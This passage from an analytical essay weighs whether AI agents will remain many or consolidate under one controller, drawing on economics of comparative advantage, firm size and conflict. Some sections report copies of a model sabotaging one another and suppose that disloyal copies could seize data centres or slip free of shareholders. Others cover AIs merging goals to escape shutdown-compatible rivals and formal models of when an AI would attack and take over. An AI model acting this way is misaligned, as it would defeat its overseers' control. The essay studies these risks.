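A lead in compute may also matter less over time. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI: Why "Meek," Low-Budget Models Could Soon Match High-Budget Performance* (2026) describes a model in which the gains in capability from additional compute shrink substantially over time, so even the companies that scale up fastest could end up with little or no advantage on prominent measures of capability. This resembles growth with a positive β and would favour plurality. But if most customers choose whichever AI model is slightly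 better, a small gap in capability could still produce a large gap in income. The paper's model is also about raw compute, which METR found doesn't explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

Revenue provides a rough check on whether the largest company grows fastest. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, even without increasing returns.

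Suppose one company has 10% of all revenue and grows tenfold every year, while another has 90% and grows 3.5-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although each company's growth rate stays the same. Anthropic was the smaller company while it was growing faster, so size can't explain its faster growth.

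## Whether specialists survive beside a general agent

An agent that outgrows all the others may still leave them work, because even an agent that is better at everything can gain by buying from a weaker one. The reason is comparative advantage, which depends on what each agent gives up to do a task, so an agent can have it without being the best at anything.

### Trade between a stronger and a weaker agent

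Suppose a general agent and a specialist each have 100 hours of running time, and both want computer programs and security audits. In an hour, the general agent can write 6 programs or do 6 audits, while the specialist can write 1 program or do 3 audits. For each audit it does, the general agent gives up one program it could have written, while the specialist gives up only a third of a program. Both can gain if the specialist does audits for the general agent in exchange for more than a third of a program, but less than one program, per audit.

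Without trade, each agent divides its time equally between programs and audits. If they trade at half a program per audit, the specialist does only audits and trades 150 of them for 75 programs. The general agent spends 75 hours on programs and 25 on audits.

| | Programs without trade | Programs with trade | Audits in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agent | 300 | 375 | 300 |
| Specialist | 50 | 75 | 150 |
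| Total | 350 | 450 | 450 |

The price of an audit determines who gains more. If the general agent is the only customer, it might push the price down to 0.36 programs. The specialist would then get 54 programs, still more than the 50 it could write alone, but its share of all programs would fall from 14% to 12%. A general agent that cared only about its share would refuse to pay more than about 0.43 programs per audit, even though paying more would still leave it with more programs than if it didn't trade.

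### Copying the general agent

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted in 2026), the economist Noah Smith imagines an amount of compute that can do either $1,000 worth of work as a doctor or $2,000 worth as an electrical engineer. A human doctor does $200 worth in the same time. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 together, so the human keeps working as a doctor even though the AI is five times as productive at it. Smith argues that cheaper compute wouldn't change this, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for the compute.

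The human doctor is safe in this example because she doesn't run on compute, but an AI specialist runs on chips that could run the general agent instead. Suppose the general agent's controller can rent any number of chips and run a copy on each. Each of those chips produces 6 programs or 6 audits an hour, so competition among the copies keeps the price of an audit at or below the price of one program. A chip running the specialist produces 3 audits an hour, worth at most 3 programs. The general agent's controller can therefore pay more rent for each chip, and the specialist loses its chips.

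But if the specialist is a small model and four copies fit on one chip, together they complete 12 audits an hour. The specialist then wins the auditing work, even though each copy is only half as fast as the general agent. So once agents can be copied, a specialist has to do more per unit of compute than the general agent in at least one kind of work to survive.

A reader raises the same objection about human workers in a comment on LessWrong's *what about the horses*. Producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting another AI worker takes about 20 minutes, so a person's comparative advantage has to be large enough to make up for that difference. Smith concedes that comparative advantage didn't save horses. They were still relatively good at pulling things when motor vehicles arrived, but the city land and human care they needed had become more valuable in other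 uses. He worries that AI could similarly outbid people for energy.

A specialist with a lower yield can still survive if it holds something that copying doesn't reproduce, such as private data, a good location, a legal right or customers' trust. Medical records stay scarce only while their owner keeps them private, since one leak could let the general agent use them indefinitely. A licence lasts as long as the government upholds it. A site beside a power station can't be copied, and a reputation may take years to build. But the owner of such an asset may not need a specialist agent. A hospital, for example, could charge the general agent for access to its records.

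### Positive pay and a vanishing share

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what people would earn if AI could do every kind of work and compute kept growing. If replicating a person's work takes α units of compute, and each unit can produce output worth A, that person can earn at most Aα, because a machine would be cheaper at any higher wage. Pay stays positive because a machine doing the job would use compute that has other uses. Restrepo expects average pay to be higher than before AGI.

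People's share of income still tends to zero as compute grows. If all human skill is equivalent to H units of compute, and the economy has Q units of actual compute, labour's share is at most H/(H + Q). When Q grows from 9 times H to 99 times H, this limit falls from 10% to 1%, even if nobody's pay changes. An AI specialist with a rare skill would face the same limit, set by how much compute the general agent would need to do the specialist's work.

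Restrepo explains why people couldn't keep some essential type of work for themselves and grow rich from it. If AI did only part of the essential work, that part would expand while the human part stayed the same size and limited the economy's growth. It would then be worth using almost any amount of compute to automate the human part. Only work that the economy can grow without, perhaps crafts or hospitality, might remain exclusively human.

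Pay can also fall too low to live on. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* accounts for resources that investment can't increase, such as land. Once technological progress slows, more and more AI workers share the same land and energy, and each additional worker produces less. In an economy of humans alone, pay can't stay below subsistence for long, because some workers would starve and the shortage of labor would push pay back up. But AI workers that need less energy than people could keep working at lower pay. The article's guess is about a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, although people might live well on dividends or welfare.

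An AI specialist must earn enough to cover its chips and electricity. If customers pay $1.50 an hour for an agent whose chip costs $2 an hour, the agent will go bankrupt even though those customers gain from every purchase.

### The case for a network of specialists

Specialists have to compete by using less compute, so the best argument for their survival is that general agents waste it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) argues that frontier models, the most capable available, are too expensive for the vast majority of tasks, and that businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. This demand could support countless specialised agents, as well as routers, programs that send each task to a suitable agent. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, specialised ones might still cost slightly less.

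In one example from Tomašev and colleagues, an agent has to write a financial report. It asks a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures, and a fourth to analyse trends by running code. Together they can do what none could do alone. Tomašev and colleagues call general intelligence that arises from such a network "patchwork AGI", and they cite a similar argument that Drexler made in 2019. They want safety researchers to take the possibility seriously, but they don't estimate its probability.

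Tests in 2026 give good support to the claim about cost. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, with 16 small models that anyone can download. The best small model matched GPT-5 overall at using software tools and was much cheaper, but frontier models still did better on long tasks that required planning.

*Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) kept a frontier model in charge but had it delegate routine work, such as running tests, to a small model on the user's own hardware. This cut the cost of the frontier model by 67% for long coding tasks and 59% for searches, with no loss of performance. The small model had 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. One with only 2 billion, which fits on a laptop, cut the coding cost by 66%. Users benefit from this, but anyone renting out such a small model can't charge much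 more than its running costs, because it is so easy to replace.

Specialised training has produced more mixed results. On the materials-science problems in *FrontierMat* (2026), it raised a small model's score from 36.7% to 55.4%, about level with OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra at 53.7%. In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026), a small specialised model beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in its own field by an average of 4.8 percentage points, though the paper says the same training would probably improve a frontier model too. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which tests reasoning about experimental evidence, four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%, compared with 37.3% for 24 general ones.

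A general model can do better when its job is narrow. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that most of the models it tested did 10% to 30% worse in a general setting than in one built for a single domain. A controller can give each copy of a general model a narrow job, so this advantage isn't limited to specialised models.

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that no single frontier model led at every kind of task in mid-2026. But a router that chose between two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, did as well on the review's tests as a perfect choice among all the models. Two leaders with different strengths could therefore coexist, but that would be far less plural than a market with many specialists.

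### Whether general models absorb the niches

The essay *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* argues that specialists' advantages don't last. Someone regularly announces a specialised system that beats the frontier models at medical diagnosis or legal reasoning. Within a few months, according to the essay, the next general model absorbs the innovation and also improves at everything else. If so, a specialist would have to find new niches faster than general models fill the old ones to survive.

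The essay also questions why advanced AIs would trade at all. People specialise and trade partly because learning is slow and they can't copy skills from one brain to another. An AI that had mastered contract law could share the relevant weights with others in moments. A unified intelligence would then need no prices or contracts among its parts, just as the two halves of a brain need none. The position paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) takes the opposite side, but even it observes that seemingly general models perform best through internal specialisation. Specialised skills could therefore thrive inside one model without separate agents.

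Readers of the essay doubted that sharing skills would be so easy. If copies keep learning on the job, their weights may diverge until a skill learned by one no longer works in another. Copies could share their experience as text instead, but a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once. An agent that loads someone else's weights also has to trust that they serve its interests. One participant replied that most jobs require little special context, which a copy could summarise for the others.

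The comparison with a brain assumes that the copies share aims as well as weights. If a buyer and a seller both use copies of the same model, the buyer's copy has instructions to get a low price and the seller's has instructions to get a high one, so the two parties will still need prices and contracts.

### Whether identical agents spread out

Identical agents may also have reason to specialise. Jang's *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* describes a talk in which Beren Millidge argued that when one strategy becomes too successful, everyone else has a strong incentive to specialise against it. Two recent experiments offered identical agents several niches, with opposite results.

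Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, used groups of eight identical learning programs and real data from six fields, including weather, air quality and cryptocurrency prices. Conditions changed from round to round, for example from clear to rainy weather, and each learner picked one of five forecasting methods. Only the most successful learner in each round updated its beliefs about which methods worked and its preference for those conditions. Li measured specialisation as

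1 − H/log R

where R is the number of possible conditions and H is the entropy of a learner's preferences, which is highest when they are evenly spread. The index is 0 for an even spread and 1 for complete specialisation.

After 500 rounds, learners that received a bonus for working in their preferred conditions scored 0.75 on average. With four possible conditions, a learner would get this score if about 92% of its preference were for one condition and the rest were divided evenly among the other three. Without the bonus, the average was 0.33, equivalent to a preference of about 70% for one condition. Learners that picked methods at random scored 0.13.

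The index measures each learner separately, so eight learners that all preferred rain would also score highly. The groups used 87% of the available methods on average, which is better evidence that the learners divided up the work. They also predicted 26.5% better than groups in which every learner used the single best method. But no learner could go bankrupt or copy a winner, and Li expects less specialisation under softer competition, with several winners per round. Li also chose the methods so that different ones worked best in different conditions. If one method were best everywhere, as a sufficiently efficient general agent would be, the learners would have no reason to choose different ones.

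In Qian's second experiment, 20 copies of Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 niches, numbered 0 to 15. The basic payout rose from zero at niche 0 to a peak at niche 12, and any agent that chose niche 0 received a separate bonus. Qian ran each of nine combinations of payout and bonus eight times.

The agents clustered in all 72 runs. An even scatter would have given their positions a variance of 21.25, but the highest variance in any run was 4.85 and the median was zero. Whenever the bonus exceeded the peak payout, all 20 agents settled at niche 0. When the two were closer, chance could decide the outcome. In one combination, seven groups settled at or near the peak and the eighth settled almost entirely at niche 0.

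However, Qian paid agents extra for choosing the same niche as their neighbours, and crowding didn't reduce anyone's payout. In a real market, agents in the same niche would share its customers. In one of Qian's combinations, the peak niche paid each agent 8.4. If 20 agents shared that sum, each would get 0.42, and any of them could earn more by moving alone to niche 1, which paid 0.7. So the experiment shows that Claude agents respond to a reward for staying together, but not that they would crowd into one niche if crowding reduced their payout.

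### When agents buy from one another at all

Comparative advantage suggests that an agent should buy whatever costs less than making it. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, derive a much stricter condition from a model in which a fixed amount of money circulates and agents care only about the long run. Agent A gets a units of benefit from each dollar it spends on its own production and b units from each dollar it spends on agent B's. If A spends a fraction p of its money on B, and B spends a fraction q of its money on A, then A ends up with q/(p + q) of all the money. Its long-run benefit per round is proportional to

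q/(p + q) × [pb + (1 − p)a]

Suppose B spends everything on A, so that q = 1. If A also spends everything on B, each holds half the money, and A's benefit is b/2. If A buys nothing, it ends up with all the money, and its benefit is a. So A buys from B only if b is at least twice a, and would refuse a product that was only 80% better than its own. The same condition applies to B, and unless both agents can at least double their benefit per dollar, neither buys anything. Even when both can, trade may never start, because an agent that buys while the other doesn't gradually loses all its money.

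Cai and colleagues also consider two powerful AI agents and two weaker humans. They assume that a dollar spent with either AI always buys more than a dollar spent with either human. The AIs then never buy from the humans, so the humans would run out of money if they kept buying from the AIs.

This result seems to contradict comparative advantage because the model leaves out the price changes on which comparative advantage depends. In the model, a weaker agent can't cut its price or switch to the work at which it is least bad. In the earlier example, the general agent gave up half a program for each audit it bought from the specialist and a whole program for each audit it did itself, so the weaker agent offered the better deal. The model is more useful for showing that buying from a rival also finances the rival. A general agent competing with a specialist for chips might therefore do its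 own audits, even if it had to give up more programs to do so.

### One owner for many specialists

As with Lenski's bacteria, many types of specialist can survive under a single owner. In Gu and Lin's system, one user runs both the frontier model and its helper. The four agents that produce the financial report could all belong to one bank, and Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents in a network may be copies of a single base model. Cai and colleagues work out a case with three agents, two of which share a controller. The third agent spends exactly as much on the pair as it would on a single trading partner, and their controller collects all of it.

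An independent specialist can also be worth buying. Suppose an auditing agent earns its owner $1 million a year but would earn the general agent's controller $1.2 million, because the controller already has more customers. Both sides would gain from a sale at a suitable price. The agent would go on doing the same audits, but there could be one fewer controller. Neither side would have reason to make the deal if the agent were worth less to the buyer than to its current owner, perhaps because customers wanted an independent auditor or because the buyer already had more agents than it could manage well.

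## How large a single agent can grow before coordination fails

A controller that could manage any number of agents well could keep buying its rivals until none were left. Human firms never get that far, and economists have studied why since the 1930s. Several of their explanations depend on employees being people, so they may not hold for a controller whose workers are all copies of one AI model.

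### Why human firms stop growing

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist at all if market prices can coordinate production. He answered that using a market costs money, because a buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each purchase. An employer can instead make one contract, in which the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits, and the employer can decide the details later.

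One enormous firm could save nearly all of those contracting costs. Coase thought firms stop well short of this because each additional task is harder to organise than the last, and managers of larger firms make more mistakes about where to put staff and equipment. Both problems get worse when the tasks are far apart or very different. A firm therefore grows until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying that task from someone else. Suppose each purchase costs $10 in searching and contracting, on top of the price of the work. If organising the first task inside the firm costs 10 cents, the second 20 cents and so on, the hundredth costs $10, and the firm stops growing there.

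Later economists looked at why organising gets harder as firms grow. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that most people dislike work, so employers have to monitor or reward them, and that people can't put everything they know into words. Hierarchies also lose information. If each of five layers of managers passes on 90% of what matters, only about 59% reaches the top.

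Some knowledge never enters the hierarchy. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because only people on the spot know many of the useful facts, such as which trucks are running half empty today. He was attacking socialist planning, but a firm that ran the whole economy would face the same problem.

### Whether the limits apply to copies of an AI

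Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that shared aims would remove most of the cost of running a large firm. Dai imagines a company in which every worker is an AGI that tries to do what the chief executive wants. None would shirk or play office politics, and each could expect honest answers from the others. Bostrom made a similar point earlier in *Superintelligence*. He also argued that an AI with perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe, which would slow the copying that trailing competitors depend on.

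Mergers have advantages, but the internal costs of a larger company normally cancel them out. Suppose one monopolist makes chips for $2 each, and another uses one chip for each unit of an AI service. Customers would take 10 units if the service were free, and they buy one fewer for each dollar added to the price. The chip maker does best by charging $6, and the service provider then does best by charging $8. They sell two units and make a combined profit of $12. If they merged, they would charge $6, sell four units and make $16. Dai expects companies run by AGIs to merge across industries for reasons like this, and sees no loss of efficiency even if copies of one AGI controlled everything. However honest the copies were with one another, customers outside the company would still have reason to hide how much they were willing to pay.

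The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies similar reasoning to information lost inside companies in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sees only filtered reports about most of what his company does. Patel imagines replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI Pichai, which could review every change to the code and answer every customer. A central AI would absorb what all the copies learned. The copies would communicate by exchanging internal states, the numbers that a model computes as it works, so almost no information would be lost. Such a company could also duplicate its best teams, which human firms can't do. Patel is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how firms of AGIs would work.

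Replying to Dai, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that his problem in large companies had been that the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily, not disloyalty. Perfectly loyal copies could have the same difficulty.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test of how well copies pool what they know. Groups of four Claude agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that should have led the group to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. After discussion, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents were right in about 85% of cases, and groups of other Claude models in 17% to 36%. These agents communicated in words, and exchanging internal states might work better.

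Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's objection by turning local know-how into data that a headquarters can copy and by increasing how much data the headquarters can process. Much simpler software had already centralised some decisions. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at its headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough, bake and hand out free samples.

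Their model has N local managers and a headquarters that can process information about K of the managers' businesses. Central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort by λ. A manager who works without headquarters gets only a fraction α of the usual return. If headquarters can acquire the managers' local knowledge, a single owner is more efficient than many when

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

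With 100 managers and an α of 0.2, coordination must multiply the return on effort by about 12 if headquarters can process ten businesses, but by just over 1.2 if it can process all 100.

The model includes α because managers put in more effort when they own their businesses and could carry on alone. A copy that shared the headquarters' aims wouldn't need this incentive, which further strengthens the case for a single owner.

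Some decisions would have to be made locally. A signal takes minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, and automated traders gain from being close to an exchange. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also mention rare situations for which there is little data, though they expect all such cases to become a smaller part of the economy. But a local decision doesn't require a separate owner, because a copy on Mars could act immediately on its own judgement and still serve the same controller as the copies on Earth.

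### Merging by agreement

Several controllers could also become one without a fight or takeover. Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* suggests that AIs might merge by combining their utility functions, which measure numerically how good each AI considers an outcome. The merged agent would pursue a compromise between the original agents' goals.

Suppose agent A has 60 units of resources and agent B has 40, and each spends a fifth of them on guarding against the other. That leaves A with 48 units to use and B with 32. If they merged, the new agent wouldn't need this protection, so it could spend 60 units on A's aims and 40 on B's. That is 25% more for each, so both have reason to merge, and one controller would replace two without either losing.

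The exact compromise matters. A simple one is to maximise the weighted sum

wU_A + (1 − w)U_B

where U_A and U_B are the two utility functions and w is the weight on A's. If utility is logarithmic, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, a w of 0.6 gives 60 units to A's aims and 40 to B's. If every unit is worth the same, however, the same formula gives A's aims all 100, because each unit adds 0.6 there and only 0.4 with B. B would then refuse to merge unless A agreed to a fixed division.

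If every large controller joined, the merged agent would fit the definition of domination, even though it would still serve many of the original aims. Controllers left outside might do much worse, because a merged majority could stop trading with them and outgrow them, as Forethought described for countries.

It's doubtful that AIs could merge like this. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* objects that they may not have explicit utility functions to combine. It also compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. A and B could instead build a new agent together and hand over their resources in stages, but they would still need to know what it wanted. Hadfield and Koh stress that even developers can't be sure what goals their current AI systems are pursuing.

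Human control would be another obstacle. Dai notes that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't, and worries that the ability to merge could give less controllable AIs a competitive advantage.

### What a giant firm would be giving up

AI may reduce the cost of buying from other firms as well as the cost of organising work inside one. Coase noticed the same thing about the telephone, which helps a manager supervise a distant branch and a buyer reach a distant supplier. If AI reduces the cost of buying more than the cost of organising, firms shrink. Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to make buying substantially easier by researching products and checking prices. The table extends the earlier example of a firm that stops at 100 tasks.

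| | Cost of each purchase | Rise in internal cost per task | Tasks inside the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10 | 10 cents | 100 |
| AI helps with organising | $10 | 5 cents | 200 |
| AI also makes buying cheaper | $2.50 | 5 cents | 50 |

In the last row, the firm is half its original size even though it has become twice as good at organising itself.

This reply to Dai assumes that internal costs keep rising as a firm grows. Suppose instead that coordinating AI copies costs 50 cents a task, however many tasks there are. If each purchase from outside costs $2.50, the firm never has reason to stop growing. If purchases cost only 40 cents, it has no reason to organise anything itself. A small change in costs could then reshape the whole economy. Hadfield and Koh describe a model with a similarly sudden change, in which falling organisational costs replace many specialised firms with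 a few large ones that operate across many industries, but not with a single firm.

A firm that took over the entire economy would also lose the market prices that help it plan. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that socialist planners would have this problem, because nobody could tell what machines and factories were worth without private owners to trade them. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats markets as an outside test of planning within firms. A firm may plan very efficiently for a while, but its profits and losses show whether the plans were any good. Patel cites this as a reason one giant firm isn't inevitable.

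Dai suggests running each division almost as a separate company, with its own accounts, and closing those whose losses outweigh their benefits to the rest of the firm. Shah worried that each division might by then be a monopoly in its field, so the firm would have nothing to replace a bad one with. A controller could keep several competing divisions in each field, though they would duplicate some work. Dai also acknowledges that many intellectuals once expected Soviet planning to outperform markets, and that their mistake is a warning about predicting the future from theory.

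Poor planning limits a firm's size only while it has rivals that can take advantage. A controller with 60% of all resources might lose its majority if it planned badly, but one with 99.9% could waste a great deal and be in no danger of losing it.

### How well teams of agents work together now

Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum. Nobody assigned them roles, but they built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

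A team of Claude Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws in code while using 27 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Agents working independently, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 while using 6.5 million. The team found about ten flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about three. But roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside the core code, in areas the independent agents weren't told to search. Within the core code, the two methods seemed comparable. They found only 12 of the same flaws, so using both was useful.

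Building a single program requires much closer cooperation than this kind of search, where one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Agents proposed code changes, which the team then had to merge into a shared version. Larger teams merged a smaller fraction of their changes, and the drop was steep for two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In teams of 80, these models proposed 876 and 980 sets of changes respectively but finished few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Making one agent the chief executive didn't help much.

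Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, merged a high fraction of its changes while its agents worked on the same files. All the models built bad games.

These agents shared a goal and ran on the same model, yet coordinating them still became harder as the team grew, as Coase described for firms. Shared aims alone therefore don't make a team easy to expand. But the improvement between model generations suggests that the limit can move quickly, so the trouble with 80 agents in 2026 may be a poor guide to how many a later model could coordinate.

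### When identical agents fail together

Copies can also cause trouble by being too similar. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. More than half built either a compiler or a ray tracer, which simulates light to draw images. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, even though they could have warned one another. When agents shared a computer system with limited capacity, they flooded it with requests. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

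Suppose a controller has 100 data centres, each run by an AI with a 1% chance per year of making a ruinous mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the controller loses about one data centre a year. If all 100 AIs are identical and face the same situation, they all fail or none do. The average loss is the same, but the controller now has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, and about a 40% chance over 50 years.

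An attacker could exploit the same weakness in every copy. *The Clone Game*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, shows that the usual measures of a population of agents can miss this weakness. The agents' total payoff can be as high as possible, and none of them could do better by changing its own strategy, yet a single attack works on them all. The paper proposes a learning method that rewards agents for making unusual choices. Across six simple games, it reduced the average success rate of attacks from 61% to 47% and kept 94% of the payoff that a standard method achieved. A large controller might accept a similar loss of payoff to make its agents more varied, although varied agents could be harder to coordinate.

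Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its tests, because they will have different experiences and won't all be Claude. Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) cites one study in which access to generative AI made behaviour in the cryptocurrency market more uniform, and another in which it had no such effect on bargaining.

A weakness in the leader reduces its share only if its rivals don't have the same weakness. If fifty controllers all rely on model A, a flaw in A could harm them all and leave their shares about the same. Rivals that copy the leader's model therefore give up a chance to overtake the leader when that model fails.

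### Whether copies keep the same aims

The case for one giant firm depends on copies of an AGI still sharing aims when they do different work. Dai compares AGIs with emulated human minds, which the researcher Carl Shulman had considered earlier. A firm that chose the best emulated person for each job would end up with workers who had different values. Dai thinks copies of one AGI could probably specialise and still share the same values.

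Current models give some reason to doubt that copies of one model would act as a single agent. When Anthropic gave three copies of one model incompatible tasks on the same machine, the copies sabotaged one another's work. Hadfield and Koh cite research that casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences.

In a large enough population of copies, at least one is likely to develop an aim that conflicts with its controller's, even if this rarely happens to any given copy. If each of 1,000 long-running copies independently has a 0.1% chance per year of doing so, there is a 63% chance that at least one will within a year. The controller could regularly restart its copies from the original version, but they would lose whatever they had learned. It could monitor them instead, but this would bring back some of the costs that shared aims were supposed to remove. A disloyal copy with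 a minor job might do little harm, but one that ran a region's data centres could take them over and become a separate controller.

The copies could also stay united and stop serving their owners. Patel expects the conflict of interest between managers and shareholders to get worse, because the AIs running a firm would know everything about it while the shareholders would know almost nothing. If the shareholders lost control, the AI would control the firm and everything it owned.

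## Attack, defence and coalitions against the leader

In most of the examples so far, controllers kept what they owned unless they sold it or went bankrupt. A controller that could break into a rival's computers or seize its data centres might win without being a better producer. Every controller would then have to decide how much to spend on attacking others and protecting itself.

### Hirshleifer's model of anarchy

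The economist Jack Hirshleifer used "anarchy" for any system whose members can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. His examples, in a book chapter, include gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago and male elephant seals fighting over females. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), he argues that anarchy differs from chaos and can last, but only under two conditions.

The first concerns how decisive fighting is. Suppose two controllers spend F₁ and F₂ on fighting, and end up with fractions p₁ and p₂ of the contested resources. Then

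p₁/p₂ = (F₁/F₂)^m

where m measures how much an advantage in force affects the result. If one controller spends twice as much as the other and m is 0.5, it gets √2, or 1.41, times as much as its rival, which is 59% of the total. If m is 2, it gets four times as much, or 80%.

An agent that gains resources in one round has more to spend in the next. The table shows a leader that starts with twice its rival's resources, assuming both always spend the same fraction on fighting.

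| m | Leader's share at the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 59% | 54% | 52% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 67% | 80% | 94% | 99.6% |

An m above 1 therefore works like increasing returns, and several parties can persist only if m is below 1.

The other condition is that each party keeps enough income to survive. A higher m makes force more rewarding, so everyone spends more on it. In a simple version of the model with two equal controllers, each does best in the long run by spending a fraction m/(2 − m) of its resources on fighting. That is a third when m is 0.5, but 82% when m is 0.9. A controller with 50 units would have 33 left for production in the first case and 9 in the second. If it needed 10 units to power and replace its chips, it would fail in the second case, even though m is below 1.

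This condition also limits how many controllers can survive. With N equal controllers sharing 100 units and an m of 0.5, each has 100/(2N − 1) units left after fighting. If each needs 10 units, five controllers can survive but six can't. Anarchy could therefore support a few controllers, but not many small ones.

The best producer isn't necessarily the best fighter. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, note that a party's share can shrink as it becomes more productive. This is an effect of comparative advantage. The more productive party gives up more output for each hour it spends on weapons, so it may arm less than its rival.

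Nobody knows what m would be for AI agents. A cyberattack that worked on every machine a rival owned would be very decisive, while a fight over data centres in twenty countries might not be. The defender may also have an advantage. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version of the formula in which one side is more likely to win when forces are equal. If the defender would win 80% of contests between equal forces, an attacker needs twice the defender's force for an even chance when m is 2, four times when m is 1, and sixteen times when m is 0.5.

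### A race between attack and defence

Hirshleifer's formula compares the strength of two sides that are both ready to fight. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider an AI that becomes powerful enough to attack before its rivals are ready. In their Lag-Attack-Defense model, a successful attack permanently disables a rival, while a completed defence protects the rival from then on. The leader prevails if

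attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second AI's development is behind the first's. If the leader needs ten days to prepare its attack, and a rival that is four days behind needs five days to prepare its defence, the rival is ready on day nine and both survive. If the defence takes seven days, it comes a day too late.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't know the three times, so they treat each as a normally distributed random variable. Two of their cases give opposite results:

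| Average lag | Average attack time | Average defence time | Chance that one agent prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | Almost 100% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | About 0.3% |

In the second case, the defence is ready after 18 units of time on average, 12 units before the attack. These results assume that the estimates are precise, with a standard deviation of only 3 for the lag. If the standard deviation were 15, the chance of a single winner in the second case would rise from 0.3% to about 22%.

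The time an AI takes to become powerful enough to attack or defend cancels out of the condition, because the model gives both AIs the same delay. This conflicts with an argument of Bostrom's. He imagines a project with a six-month lead that needs nine months to reach a point where progress speeds up, and three more to reach superintelligence. It would become superintelligent three months before its rival reached the faster phase. This makes no difference in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, which makes the strong assumption that a finished defence works against an attacker of any ability. If a much more capable attacker could get through any defence, faster growth would favour the leader.

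Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that attack will often be quicker than defence. Suppose the defender's software has 100 flaws and each side has time to find one. There is a 99% chance that they find different flaws, in which case the attacker gets in. The defender is safe only after finding nearly all the flaws, so defence can have the advantage when both sides spend heavily on security, even if attack has it when they spend little. AI agents that search for flaws cheaply, like the Claude teams in Anthropic's test, could help either side, though a defender can search its own code before anyone attacks.

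The lag is also shorter when more projects are close to the frontier, because the gaps in capability between them are smaller. A sudden jump in one project's capability would lengthen the lag.

### When an agent would choose to attack

In the basic model, the leader always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let agents weigh the possible outcomes. If V is the value of a victorious attack to the agent, L the value of a failed one and P the value of not attacking, an agent that maximises expected utility attacks when its chance of victory is above

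(P − L)/(V − L)

The threshold varies greatly with what the agent wants and what failure would cost it:

| Situation | V | P | L | Chance of victory needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure costs little | 100 | 50 | 40 | 17% |
| Failure brings severe retaliation | 100 | 50 | −100 | 75% |
| Peace already satisfies most of the agent's goals | 100 | 95 | 40 | 92% |

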